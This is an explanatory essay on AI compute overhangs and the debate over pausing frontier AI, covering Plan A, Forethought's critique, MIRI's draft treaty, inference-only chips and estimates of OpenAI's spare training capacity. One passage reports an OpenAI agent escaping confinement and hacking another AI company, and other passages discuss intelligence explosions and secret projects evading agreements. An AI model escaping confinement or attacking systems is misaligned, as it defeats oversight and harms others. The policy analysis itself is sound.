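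There are good reasons to think later years are worth more. Researchers can study dangerous behaviour directly once a system shows it, and governments tend to write rules after they have seen a problem. Christiano thinks most of the safety community's work is worth less than a tenth as much as work done close to a catastrophe. One commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* guessed that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. At that ratio, half a year during takeoff would be worth five years now.

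The half-year figure is less well supported. A researcher at AI Impacts replied to Christiano that, in the group's data on AI and other technologies, a large advance seemed to have no effect on the rate of progress afterwards. If that's right, speeding up by a year now brings all later progress forward by a year, with no slowdown to offset it. The researcher called the work "super preliminary", with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics, so it gives only some reason to doubt the half-year figure.

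Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that nobody can clearly separate using up an existing overhang from discovering new abilities, so a researcher who means to do the first may end up doing the second. It also argues that if every safety researcher accepted the case for scaling early, their small accelerations would add up.

Christiano said in the same exchange that faster progress had probably gone from helpful to harmful around GPT-3, though he thought it fairly likely that he would later change his mind. So by 2023 he was using the overhang argument to say that faster progress was less bad than it looked. Altman goes further and uses it as a reason to prefer AGI soon.

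### Coordination, and what the proponents say now

Altman also preferred AGI soon because it might make coordination easier. In 2023 only a handful of companies, all Western, could train the most capable models, and most of them accepted that AI could be dangerous. Commercial pressure would probably bring in more companies, some less careful. A LessWrong commenter found this argument plausible but thought OpenAI had undermined it by releasing ChatGPT, which brought AGI closer and made coordination harder.

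Companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. They can choose whether to speed up now, and doing so could be a good bet under uncertainty. One commenter imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, alignment is hard and takeoff is fast whatever companies do, and speeding up lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the other, overhangs matter a lot, and speeding up raises the chance from 5% to 50%. The average chance of survival is 25% if companies speed up and 3% if they hold back. This result depends almost entirely on the 50% figure, a guess that assumes early scaling doesn't enlarge the overhang.

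In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute for new models, and that slowing down at critical junctures would probably be important. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared this plan to slow down later to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

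In July 2026 Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Park's *Altman Calls for Pacing AI Development* reports the remark and recalls that in 2023 he thought an open letter calling for a pause lacked technical nuance. The change followed an incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped confinement and hacked another AI company. Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development* reports Altman as saying that OpenAI had stopped training that model. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed a petition, signed by 1,224 AI workers, for regulation to pace frontier AI development. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed.

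*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules. Later that month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry in an essay to pace frontier AI development. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to have outside evaluators work inside the company.

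These statements fit the 2023 plan, in which companies scale early and slow down near the danger. It is less clear whether the companies will slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how slowing down alone would put any single lab at a disadvantage. Scaling early was supposed to make this coordination problem easier to solve.

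The slowdown would also have to cover chips, since an overhang will build up if OpenAI's training runs stop growing while the hardware it ordered in 2025 keeps arriving.

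## The view that a pause builds a dangerous overhang

If AI companies stopped training larger models while factories kept delivering chips, whoever resumed training would have more chips to use. This became one of the main objections to a pause in 2023, after thousands of people signed an open letter asking companies to pause for six months. Later that year, people worried about AI held an online debate on whether a pause would help, which Scott Alexander summarised in *Pause For Thought* on Astral Codex Ten. The organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a six-month pause, though many of the debaters had signed the letter.

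As Alexander explains the objection, AI improves because people find better algorithms and because hardware gets faster and cheaper. A short pause would slow algorithmic progress very slightly, since researchers would have fewer large models to test ideas on, and it wouldn't slow hardware progress at all. When the pause ended, every company would rush to train models on the better hardware, so six months of gradual progress would arrive in one jump. He also reports that most people think companies need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run. If that's right, a six-month pause would cause little delay and little overhang.

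In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose estimated the hardware overhang that longer pauses could create. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar bought on graphics chips doubled every 2.5 years. If that trend continued, the same money would buy 16 times as much compute after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole gain immediately.

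Training compute has been doubling about every six months, so the sixteenfold increase that Belrose's measure gives for a ten-year pause equals about two years of ordinary growth. By the same measure, a six-month pause lets the same money buy only about 15% more computing. But her measure covers only the price of computing. Factories also make more chips each year, and companies may have more money to spend on them. Newman estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing more than fourfold a year, a rate that would roughly double it in six months. That pace might not last through a long pause, because companies would have less reason to buy chips they couldn't use for training.

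Belrose expects any realistic pause to leave chip research alone, because people also use graphics chips for games and science. She thinks lifting the pause gradually would only partly help. Suppose governments spread the end of a ten-year pause over five years. Hardware would double four times during the pause and twice more during those five years, so the permitted hardware would have to double six times in five years, three times the usual rate. Even over twenty years, it would have to improve at 1.5 times the usual rate. She also doubts that governments would be so patient, since countries outside the pause would be catching up and the pressure to lift it would grow.

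### Why a jump is worse than the same progress spread out

The objection assumes that sudden progress is more dangerous than gradual progress to the same level of capability. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps. Developers make a system safe by repeatedly running it and correcting what it does wrong, and a jump leaves less time for this. When progress is gradual, they can also use a well-tested AI from the previous generation to check the new one.

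For example, suppose training compute grows sixteenfold over two years and developers release a model at each doubling. They get four chances to find a fault, and each time they check the new model with the help of one trained on half as much compute. If the same growth comes in a single step after a pause, they get one chance, and the best model they trust was trained on a sixteenth as much compute as the new one.

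Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that after a pause the rest of society would also have missed the chance to learn from weaker systems and adapt to living with them.

The value of the extra rounds depends on whether the faults of weaker systems resemble those of stronger ones. Belrose cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as agreeing that having only one try is very dangerous. But their worry is about the first system that people can't correct after a mistake, and a gradual approach would still reach such a system. They want a ban that also covers computing infrastructure and research on algorithms, so that much less hardware and algorithmic progress would accumulate.

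A pause could also give safety researchers useful time. Belrose expects safety research to stall if researchers can only study models no stronger than GPT-4, as she thinks it did before GPT-3. Alexander accepts that the extra time has some value, but says it would be more useful just before dangerous AI arrives, when researchers have better models to study.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

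Bostrom's working paper asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, given that it might kill them and might also cure ageing. He lists fourteen ways a pause could do harm. In one, AI development stops but hardware and algorithms keep improving, and when the pause ends, the overhang leads to explosive advances that are riskier than steady progress would have been. In a more extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, and nobody can control who runs them.

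He doesn't estimate how large the overhang would be or how likely it is, and his calculations of the best waiting time leave it out. In his simplest model, the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls as safety research advances, so that after t years it is

p₀ × e^(−rt)

where r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. Waiting has a cost because people keep dying of other causes, at a rate he sets at 2.5% a year. If p₀ is 50% and research cuts the risk by 10% a year, his formula gives a best wait of about nine years.

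A crude way to represent an overhang is to assume that the growing stock of chips raises the risk a little each year while research lowers it. If the added risk cancels four-fifths of the yearly improvement, the best wait in the same model falls from nine years to zero. Nobody knows whether the real effect is nearly that large, but the recommended wait is sensitive to it.

Bostrom's more detailed models support moving quickly until AGI is possible, then pausing for months or perhaps a few years before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, because researchers can then study the real system. A pause this short gives chips less time to accumulate. But the finished model already exists, so any new chips could run more copies of it as soon as the pause ends. A late pause therefore adds to the hardware overhang for running models, while a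 pause long before human-level AI adds mainly to the overhang for training them.

### Plan A, which holds back software while compute grows

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a much longer slowdown. The project calls it Plan A and recommends it. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wants to prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research so that progress keeps to "a more historic pace", according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with him.

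In the version that Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both sides can inspect. They set a ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts, and millions or billions of these AIs work on alignment and on most other problems. (Alexander contributed some of the writing to Plan A, though the post gives his own opinions.)

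The plan does not slow down further, partly because of a worry about overhangs. Chips and algorithms improve every year, and eventually a university's computers might be enough to train a dangerous AI. An agreement between countries that don't trust each other would then stop working, because anyone could hide a few machines. This is close to Bostrom's extreme case.

But the plan also creates a very large stock of chips. It restricts software progress from about 2030 and gets most of its gains in ability from more compute. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, published the same month by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a reason for relying on compute. With plenty of it, developers can use huge models that reason in readable text, and don't need smaller models that reason in internal codes people can't follow.

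Holding back software also changes which overhangs remain when human-level AI arrives. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a simple model of maximum takeoff speed, treats investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency as separate overhangs, and holds that developers can shrink one only by enlarging the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human-level AI needs a millionfold increase in effective compute. Developers who improve both chips and software might get a factor of a thousand from each. If a treaty freezes software, the whole increase has to come from chips. When human-level AI arrives, the world then has a thousand times as much physical compute as it would have without the freeze, and AI researchers can still find the thousandfold software gain.

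According to Forethought, the AI Futures Project is "well aware" of the danger of building up this much compute under an agreement. This is why its plan relies on a threat to destroy the data centres of a country that cheats.

### How fast an explosion could be if the deal fails

Forethought compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with dry wood. It estimates the danger from the project's own figures, in which the world's compute grows about fivefold (0.7 orders of magnitude) a year from 2030 to 2033, or about a hundredfold in total. Another year at that rate, followed by six years at about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, gives a second hundredfold increase by 2040.

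The AI Futures Project also estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes a software intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, a hundredfold increase makes it about 25 times faster (5²), and a ten-thousandfold increase makes it about 625 times faster (5⁴), which Forethought rounds to 600.

| If the deal fails in | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | How long a one-year explosion would take |
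| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 1× | 1× | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100× | 25× | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000× | About 600× | Less than a day |

These figures are uncertain even if the method is right. The project gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year for the later 2030s. That range alone puts the 2040 speed-up between about 240 and 1,600 times. How strongly the explosion responds to compute matters even more. If each tenfold increase in compute made the explosion only three times faster, the speed-ups would be 9 and 81 times.

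A one-year explosion is also only a starting assumption. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, another Forethought paper, estimates a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into that time.

In the meantime, the chips in Plan A would be running the AIs that do most of the world's work. But they would already be installed, powered and connected, so a government that controlled its data centres could quickly switch them to AI research. This would reduce its output, and other countries might notice the drop. If nobody stopped the switch, people would have very little time to react. AI systems that monitor other AI systems could also run faster on the larger stock of chips, but a government would still need days to decide what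 to do.

### Banned algorithms and a growing number of actors

Plan A also builds up an algorithmic overhang. Companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Forethought argues that a country that broke the agreement could gain a large advantage almost instantly by using all the banned methods at once.

Usually nobody knows how long it will take to find the missing methods in an algorithmic overhang. Here the methods would already be public, and only a rule would prevent people from using them. "Almost instantly" may still be too strong, because the first people to use a method in a large training run may have to fix problems with it, and the run itself takes time.

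A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement noted that the large stock of compute also makes an algorithmic discovery more valuable. If most progress comes from chips while software stands still, an easy breakthrough in algorithms has a much greater effect than it would if chips were limited and software could advance.

More companies and countries could also start an intelligence explosion. By 2040 the world would have 10,000 times as much compute as in 2030, so anyone with 0.01% of it would have as much as the whole world had when the agreement began. In Forethought's figures, the United States' share of compute also falls from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20% and the rest of the world's from 12% to 45%.

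Forethought thinks the overhang makes the agreement less stable. One project that secretly ran an intelligence explosion could have superintelligence within a week and gain a decisive advantage. A government that feared this might run one first. If the agreement collapsed openly, the race that followed would be faster and more dangerous than one without Plan A.

### Who should worry about it

Forethought says its argument matters little to someone who already thinks an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to cause human extinction, because making the explosion a hundred times faster can't make things much worse. The argument matters much more to someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects a shortage of compute to prevent an explosion, because the extra chips could then cause one that would not otherwise have happened.

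The difference is easy to calculate. Call the chance of catastrophe p₀ with no agreement, p₁ if the agreement holds and p₂ if it collapses. The agreement lowers the overall risk as long as the chance of collapse is below

(p₀ − p₁) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)

A pessimist whose figures are 99%, 50% and 100% gets a result of 98%, and so should support the agreement even if it will almost certainly collapse. A more optimistic person whose figures are 10%, 5% and 40% gets one in seven, and most people would probably expect a ten-year agreement between rival powers to have a higher risk of collapse than that. Alexander's own examples aren't encouraging, since the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, though he notes that the START treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades.

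The chance of catastrophe after a collapse also depends on when the agreement fails. There would be little extra compute and little extra knowledge about safety if it failed in its first year. If it fails in the late 2030s, the explosion could be hundreds of times faster, but billions of AIs may have spent years on alignment research. Forethought calculated the speed of the explosion but not the value of that research, though it accepts that the extra compute could make AI safer.

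Forethought leans towards the reverse plan, in which countries stop adding chips and raise AI's abilities slowly through better software. This would leave much less unused capacity if the agreement failed. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware, and the resulting AIs would probably be harder to understand. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement guessed that tight limits on compute could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

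Forethought isn't sure which plan is safer, so it recommends starting with the one that is easier to reverse. Countries that begin with software can build chips later if they need them, but reversing a chip buildout would mean destroying data centres and factories that people had come to depend on. In Plan A, for example, governments pay every citizen a dividend tied to the amount of compute, and by 2035 the dividend is worth $1.6 million a year.

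## The view that overhang is a weak objection to a pause

Many supporters of a pause accept that unused capacity would build up during one, but reject opponents' conclusion. People can use the prospect of an overhang to argue that a pause would do less good than expected, that it would do more harm than good, or that nobody should campaign for one. They often give evidence that a pause would lose some of its benefit, then conclude that it would be dangerous.

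### What each claim requires

An opponent who says that a pause helps less than it seems only has to show that developers would later make up some of the lost progress. If they make up one year of progress right after a three-year pause, the pause has still delayed superintelligence by two years, so someone can accept this objection and still support the pause.

Showing that a pause does harm is much harder, because the damage from the overhang must outweigh the benefit of the delay. The stock must keep growing while training stops, and developers must be able to use it within months. Their faster progress afterward must also shorten the period when researchers learn the most about dangerous systems.

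Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a pause the first systems close to human level would arrive in year 4 and superintelligence in year 6. During a three-year pause, chips and methods accumulate at half the usual rate, which adds up to a year and a half of normal progress. Developers then use all of it in the six months after the pause.

| | No pause | Pause in years 0 to 3 | Pause in years 4 to 7 |
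| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligence arrives | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 8 |
| Standstill close to human level | None | None | 3 years |
| Progress from there to superintelligence takes | 2 years | 2 years | 1 year |

The early pause gains two years without shortening the final stretch, because developers use up the stock on systems still far from human level. The late pause also gains two years but halves the final stretch. The late pause does harm only if a year of that stretch is worth more than three years spent studying a system that isn't changing. Bostrom expects such study to be very productive, while Belrose thinks researchers need stronger models to make progress.

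Developers also need time to use an overhang, because training runs take months and each model builds on lessons from the last. If using it takes as long as the final stretch of development would have taken without a pause, the pause doesn't shorten that stretch. If the stretch would have lasted only a few months, a pause could shorten it by a few months at most.

One participant in a LessWrong discussion described how a harmful late pause might come about. Governments might act only after AI had cost many people their jobs and was close to automating AI research. If algorithm research continued, a small gain in efficiency could let developers get around the limit. Another participant replied that, to do harm, the pause would also have to be long enough for chips to accumulate but too short for useful safety work, and that governments might act earlier, after a frightening accident.

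The claim that nobody should campaign for a pause also depends on politics. Someone might think a thorough pause would help but expect campaigners to get only a limit on the largest training runs. One LessWrong commenter thinks no stricter pause is realistic, and that such a limit would leave about 90% of the overhang problem because work on chips and algorithms would continue. A Plan A co-author warns that a badly run pause can use up political support for a better one. These are reasons to choose carefully what to campaign for, but they are weaker against a design that limits the stock.

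### Whether chips would keep improving

Another LessWrong commenter estimated the overhang from a three-year pause at about 32,000-fold. In that time, Nvidia might release three generations of chips, each four times better than the last, which gives a factor of 64. The commenter also assumed a factor of at least 64 from better algorithms and a factor of 8 from developers doubling their budgets each year.

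The estimate's factors for chips and budgets multiply to 512. Training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, or 64-fold over three years without a pause. The estimate therefore implies that physical compute would grow eight times as much during a pause as it normally would. Belrose's trend in the price of computing gives a factor of only about 2.3 from better hardware, instead of 64.

People who think overhang is a weak objection also expect a pause to slow each of these trends. If developers can't train larger models, they have less reason to order chips, so chipmakers invest less in new designs and factories, power companies build less, and fewer people enter the field. The supporting evidence is that rising demand has already led companies to try to restart nuclear power plants to supply nearby data centres.

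Critics reply, like Belrose, that chips have other buyers, and they add that people would still want to run existing models. One critic expects cuts in hardware research to take a few years to begin because companies have committed money in advance. A commenter on an AI Impacts analysis of whether other technologies developed hardware overhangs objects that most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, while AI might be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

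The argument about demand is stronger for long pauses. A chipmaker might keep building through a six-month halt because it expects customers to return, but would find this much harder to justify for ten years. The argument weakens as people use AI more, because demand for running models can keep factories busy without any new training.

### Pauses without a fixed end

Governments can foresee a jump after a pause, so they don't have to lift every restriction on a date chosen years earlier. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* describes how society might become reluctant to resume, and might extend the pause repeatedly or lift it only very slowly. The essay considers this a plausible way for a temporary pause to have much the same effect as an indefinite one. That would make a sudden jump less likely, but it would also mean a much longer wait for AI's benefits.

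The end of a pause can also depend on safety research. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Jakub Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. He would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He didn't say what the first limit should be or when it might apply.

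A limit on perplexity applies to the finished model, so it stays equally strict when chips or algorithms improve. But it doesn't stop chips and algorithmic improvements from accumulating, and it doesn't capture the gains models make by reasoning before they answer. Pachocki's proposal also allows for other measurements.

Waiting for a milestone is difficult if chips keep accumulating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause and pay to monitor each other. Cooperation lasts as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. As compute grows, a country that cheats needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, so its rival has less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can last 18.9 months. That figure depends on the example's assumptions, but the mechanism would also affect a pause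 with no planned end. The remedy is to limit the stock of compute, the rate at which people can use it, or both.

### Restricting research as well as training

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a halt, led by the United States and China, that could last decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only those two countries paused, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up.

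The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of Byrnes's figure for GPT-4's training compute. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Governments would locate existing AI chips, move them into monitored facilities and track new ones. People could keep using current AI systems.

The draft also restricts research on better algorithms, because they would weaken the limit on training compute. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a lasting halt needs limits on both chips and research. He cites a study of the innovations behind the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of those innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s, a kind of Nvidia data-centre chip. The total computation was around 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the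 level at which the treaty starts monitoring a training run. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

Research also needs large experiments, however, because many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one. These experiments use enough chips to be easier to detect. Scher also estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, a small enough group to watch. He guesses, informally, that a ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress fell in proportion, ten years of restrictions would allow between about one month and one year of normal algorithmic progress. The real amount would probably be larger, since the remaining researchers could pick the most promising ideas. AI systems that do research could make it larger still, because they are easy to copy and easier to hide than human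 scientists.

The treaty limits the stock of methods that people have found but not used. It doesn't directly limit the stock of chips, since factories can keep producing them for customers who run existing models, and those chips would be available for training if the treaty collapsed. A research ban also doesn't reduce the gains that nobody has found yet. When it ended, researchers could search for them with all the chips accumulated in the meantime.

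### Chips that can't usefully train models

More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause" in an October 2026 working paper. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the proposal to Nautilus. For about ten years, factories would make *inference-only chips* instead of chips that can train frontier models. The inference-only chips would restrict certain operations that are needed to train a model but not to run one. Manufacturers could also set them up to run only approved models.

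Manufacturers could go further and build one approved model's design and parameters into some inference-only chips, according to *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by three of the researchers. Such chips already exist, but few customers want them because a better model soon comes out. A pause would make them more attractive.

This proposal would limit the hardware overhang for training. As factories make more inference-only chips, governments would phase out the older chips that can train, so fewer chips would be available for a sudden large training run. Anyone who wanted to resume large-scale training would have to make new chips first, which would give other countries time to notice.

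The effect on overhang in the running sense depends on the chip's design. A country with millions of chips that each have one model built in couldn't use them to run a newly trained superintelligence. Chips that can run any model could run it, and the stock of them would grow throughout the pause. Chips that accept only approved models would be useful to a cheat only if someone could break the restriction.

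Existing chips are the main difficulty in the first years of a pause. The researchers want governments to register the vast majority of them, using sales and tax records, and to verify that their owners aren't training models. They concede in Mint that a pause might not last without a thorough census. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips, an operation that would be hard to hide, and says OpenAI has more hardware than all of China.

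Better training methods would make it easier to evade a pause. If efficiency tripled every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, a secret project with 1,000 chips could, after a little over four years, match in the same time a run that now takes about 100,000 chips. The researchers accept that the length of a workable pause depends on such gains. They also suggest internationally governed centres where scientists could openly use training-capable chips, which would keep some of the existing chips in use.

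A rule about how companies use ordinary chips would be quicker to introduce. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as a stopgap, that governments could require companies to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. This would limit how companies use their chips but not how many they have, so a company could switch back to training as soon as the rule ended.

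Inspectors would need to check compliance with such a rule, for example by rerunning a sample of the computations. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, supports work on these checks but warns against relying on them alone. The alternative, verifying that training stays within agreed limits, is arguably harder but would let some training continue.

### Freezing hardware and letting software advance

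Forethought's alternative to Plan A requires freezing the stock of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says that halting new production is feasible because there are so few suppliers. TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, three firms make their high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. A LessWrong commenter favoured a pause on chip factories, arguing that a factory delayed by five years can't make up the lost time the way software can.

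A freeze stops the hardware overhang from growing in either sense, but it leaves existing chips in place. Governments may not know where many of them are. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), new production is considerably easier to track than chips already sold. If better software leaked, the owners of untracked chips could use it too.

The same chips could also run more copies of a model as software improved. If each year of progress halved the compute needed to run a model of a given ability, the frozen stock of chips could run 32 times as many copies after five years. The algorithmic overhang would shrink to the extent that developers found and used improvements, and people would see the results gradually.

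One of Plan A's authors estimates that if companies published all their training code, about 38% of total AI progress would leak in a form that secret projects could use. If researchers worked in long isolation instead, 7% would leak. Both estimates assume that half of progress comes from algorithms and data and half from compute. Under a hardware freeze, nearly all progress would come from algorithms and data, which leak more easily than finished models, so a larger share would leak.

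### Spending spare compute on safety

Plan A relies on plentiful compute partly so that models can reason in readable text. It uses the term *safety tax* for the extra compute that a safer method like this needs. If readable reasoning needs ten times the compute, a world with a hundred times as many chips can use it and still have ten times as much useful capacity as before.

With a fixed number of chips, using the same extra compute for safety means giving up something else. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that safety work, customers and research on stronger models all compete for the same chips. A freeze would therefore make companies less willing to use safe methods that need a lot of compute, though a government could still require them.

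Using compute this way doesn't remove the overhang. If the agreement collapsed, a developer could switch back to the method that needs less compute and gain the factor of ten as soon as it had trained a model that used it. The chips that had been used for safety would then speed up the race. Plan A proposes making the chips easy to destroy if this happens. In its scenario, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its data centres there, but each could destroy its own before the other seized them.

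The same Plan A author puts the chance of a great future at 95% if a ten-year version of the plan goes well, 50% under a simple ten-year slowdown enforced by compute caps, and 20% with no slowdown. A co-author estimates about a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. Even if every breakdown ended in disaster, Plan A would still offer about a 48% chance of a great future, more than twice the 20% without a slowdown. These are personal guesses, and the comparison depends heavily on the 20% figure. If that figure were 60%, the same breakdown risk could make Plan A the worse choice.

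## How much larger training runs could be with today's chips

The arguments over a pause depend partly on how much spare hardware developers have before any pause begins. A rough measure of the hardware overhang in its training sense is the *slack ratio*:

largest run a leading company could do in about 100 days on chips it already has ÷ largest run known

A ratio of 1 means there is no overhang in this sense. A ratio of 10 means that a company could train with ten times as much compute without buying more chips, a jump equal to about seventeen months of growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year. A hundred days is a realistic length for a run. GPT-4's took 90 to 100 days, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), and Epoch AI estimates 90 to 165 days for GPT-4.5, a larger model released in early 2025.

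### The sum for OpenAI

This calculation is easiest for OpenAI, the only leading developer that has published its computing capacity over several years. That capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert power into chips, using the mix of chips that Nvidia sold each year and the power each server draws. The result is given in *H100-equivalents* (H100e), the number of H100s that would match the computing power of a mixed fleet. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from its reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million, so the estimate is fairly solid.

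The number of operations these chips can do per second depends on *precision*, the number of bits that represent each number. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, the precision used for H100e, but about half as many at 16 bits. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 16 bits unless a developer reports otherwise, and only one model in their sample used 8 bits.

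Chips also run well below their rated speed, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. Denain and Wu assume that developers get 15% to 35% of the rated speed in *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns by predicting text. At 30%, the sum is

1.74 million chips × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 8.64 million seconds × 0.3 ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. So OpenAI's slack ratio at the end of 2025 was about 9. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following.

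| Assumption | Largest run in 100 days (FLOP) | Slack ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.74 million H100e, 16-bit, 30% of rated speed | 4.5 × 10²⁷ | 9 |
| 1.25 million H100e | 3.2 × 10²⁷ | 6 |
| 2.19 million H100e | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 11 |
| 15% of rated speed | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 4.5 |
| 45% of rated speed | 6.7 × 10²⁷ | 13 |
| 8-bit precision | 8.9 × 10²⁷ | 18 |
| Only the half of the fleet that does research | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 4.5 |

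Using the whole fleet gives a ratio of about 3 if its size and speed are both at the low end of their ranges, and 34 if every input is at the high end.

The whole fleet is also spread across data centres owned by Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. Chips in one run have to exchange results constantly, which is easiest when they are in one place. Lee estimated in December 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, then the largest AI data centre, could do about 70 training runs the size of GPT-4's in the time GPT-4's took. That is roughly 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or three times the compute used to train Grok 4. Lee expected a larger site, xAI's Colossus 2, to more than double that by the end of 2026. So even a company limited to one site would have had some room for a larger run, though less than the calculation for the whole fleet suggests.

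Other developers had less than OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of 1.58 million H100e for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, just under a million for Meta's AI lab and 615,000 for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The same calculation gives slack ratios of about 8, 6, 5 and 3 respectively. Together with OpenAI's, these fleets come to about 6.1 million H100e, so a government that pooled them could in principle do a training run thirty times larger than Grok 4's.

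### Why 2026 is harder to estimate

Nobody outside the companies has a good estimate of the compute used to train the closed models of 2026. The slack ratio divides by that compute, so it is no more reliable than the estimate.

OpenAI's fleet grew fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) considers the same growth plausible in 2026. The company would then have about 7 million H100e at the end of the year, enough for a 100-day run of 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the largest runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued, the largest run at the end of 2026 would be about 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the slack ratio would be about 3. If Grok 4 were still the largest run, the ratio would be 36.

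The only public clue to how much compute OpenAI used to train its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is William Fithian's estimate that the run took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If those were Nvidia's newer GB200s, each worth about 2.5 H100s, and ran at 30% of their rated speed for five months, the run used about 10²⁷ FLOP and the ratio would be about 18. Because Fithian's chip count is a minimum, the true ratio could be much lower.

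A ratio of around 10 may also be fairly ordinary. At the end of 2023 OpenAI had about 103,000 H100e, enough for 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, or 13 times GPT-4's training run. That run was more than a year old by then, which inflates the ratio. A developer needs most of its chips for things other than its largest run, so a ratio well above 1 isn't enough to show that it has unused hardware.

### What the other chips are doing

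OpenAI's cloud bill is the best evidence of how it divides its compute. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 the company spent about $1.8 billion on running models for users and $5 billion on research and development. The research figure includes a guess about how OpenAI's accounts spread research costs over several years. About $500 million, a tenth of the research spending, went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released or announced. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that the company never released.

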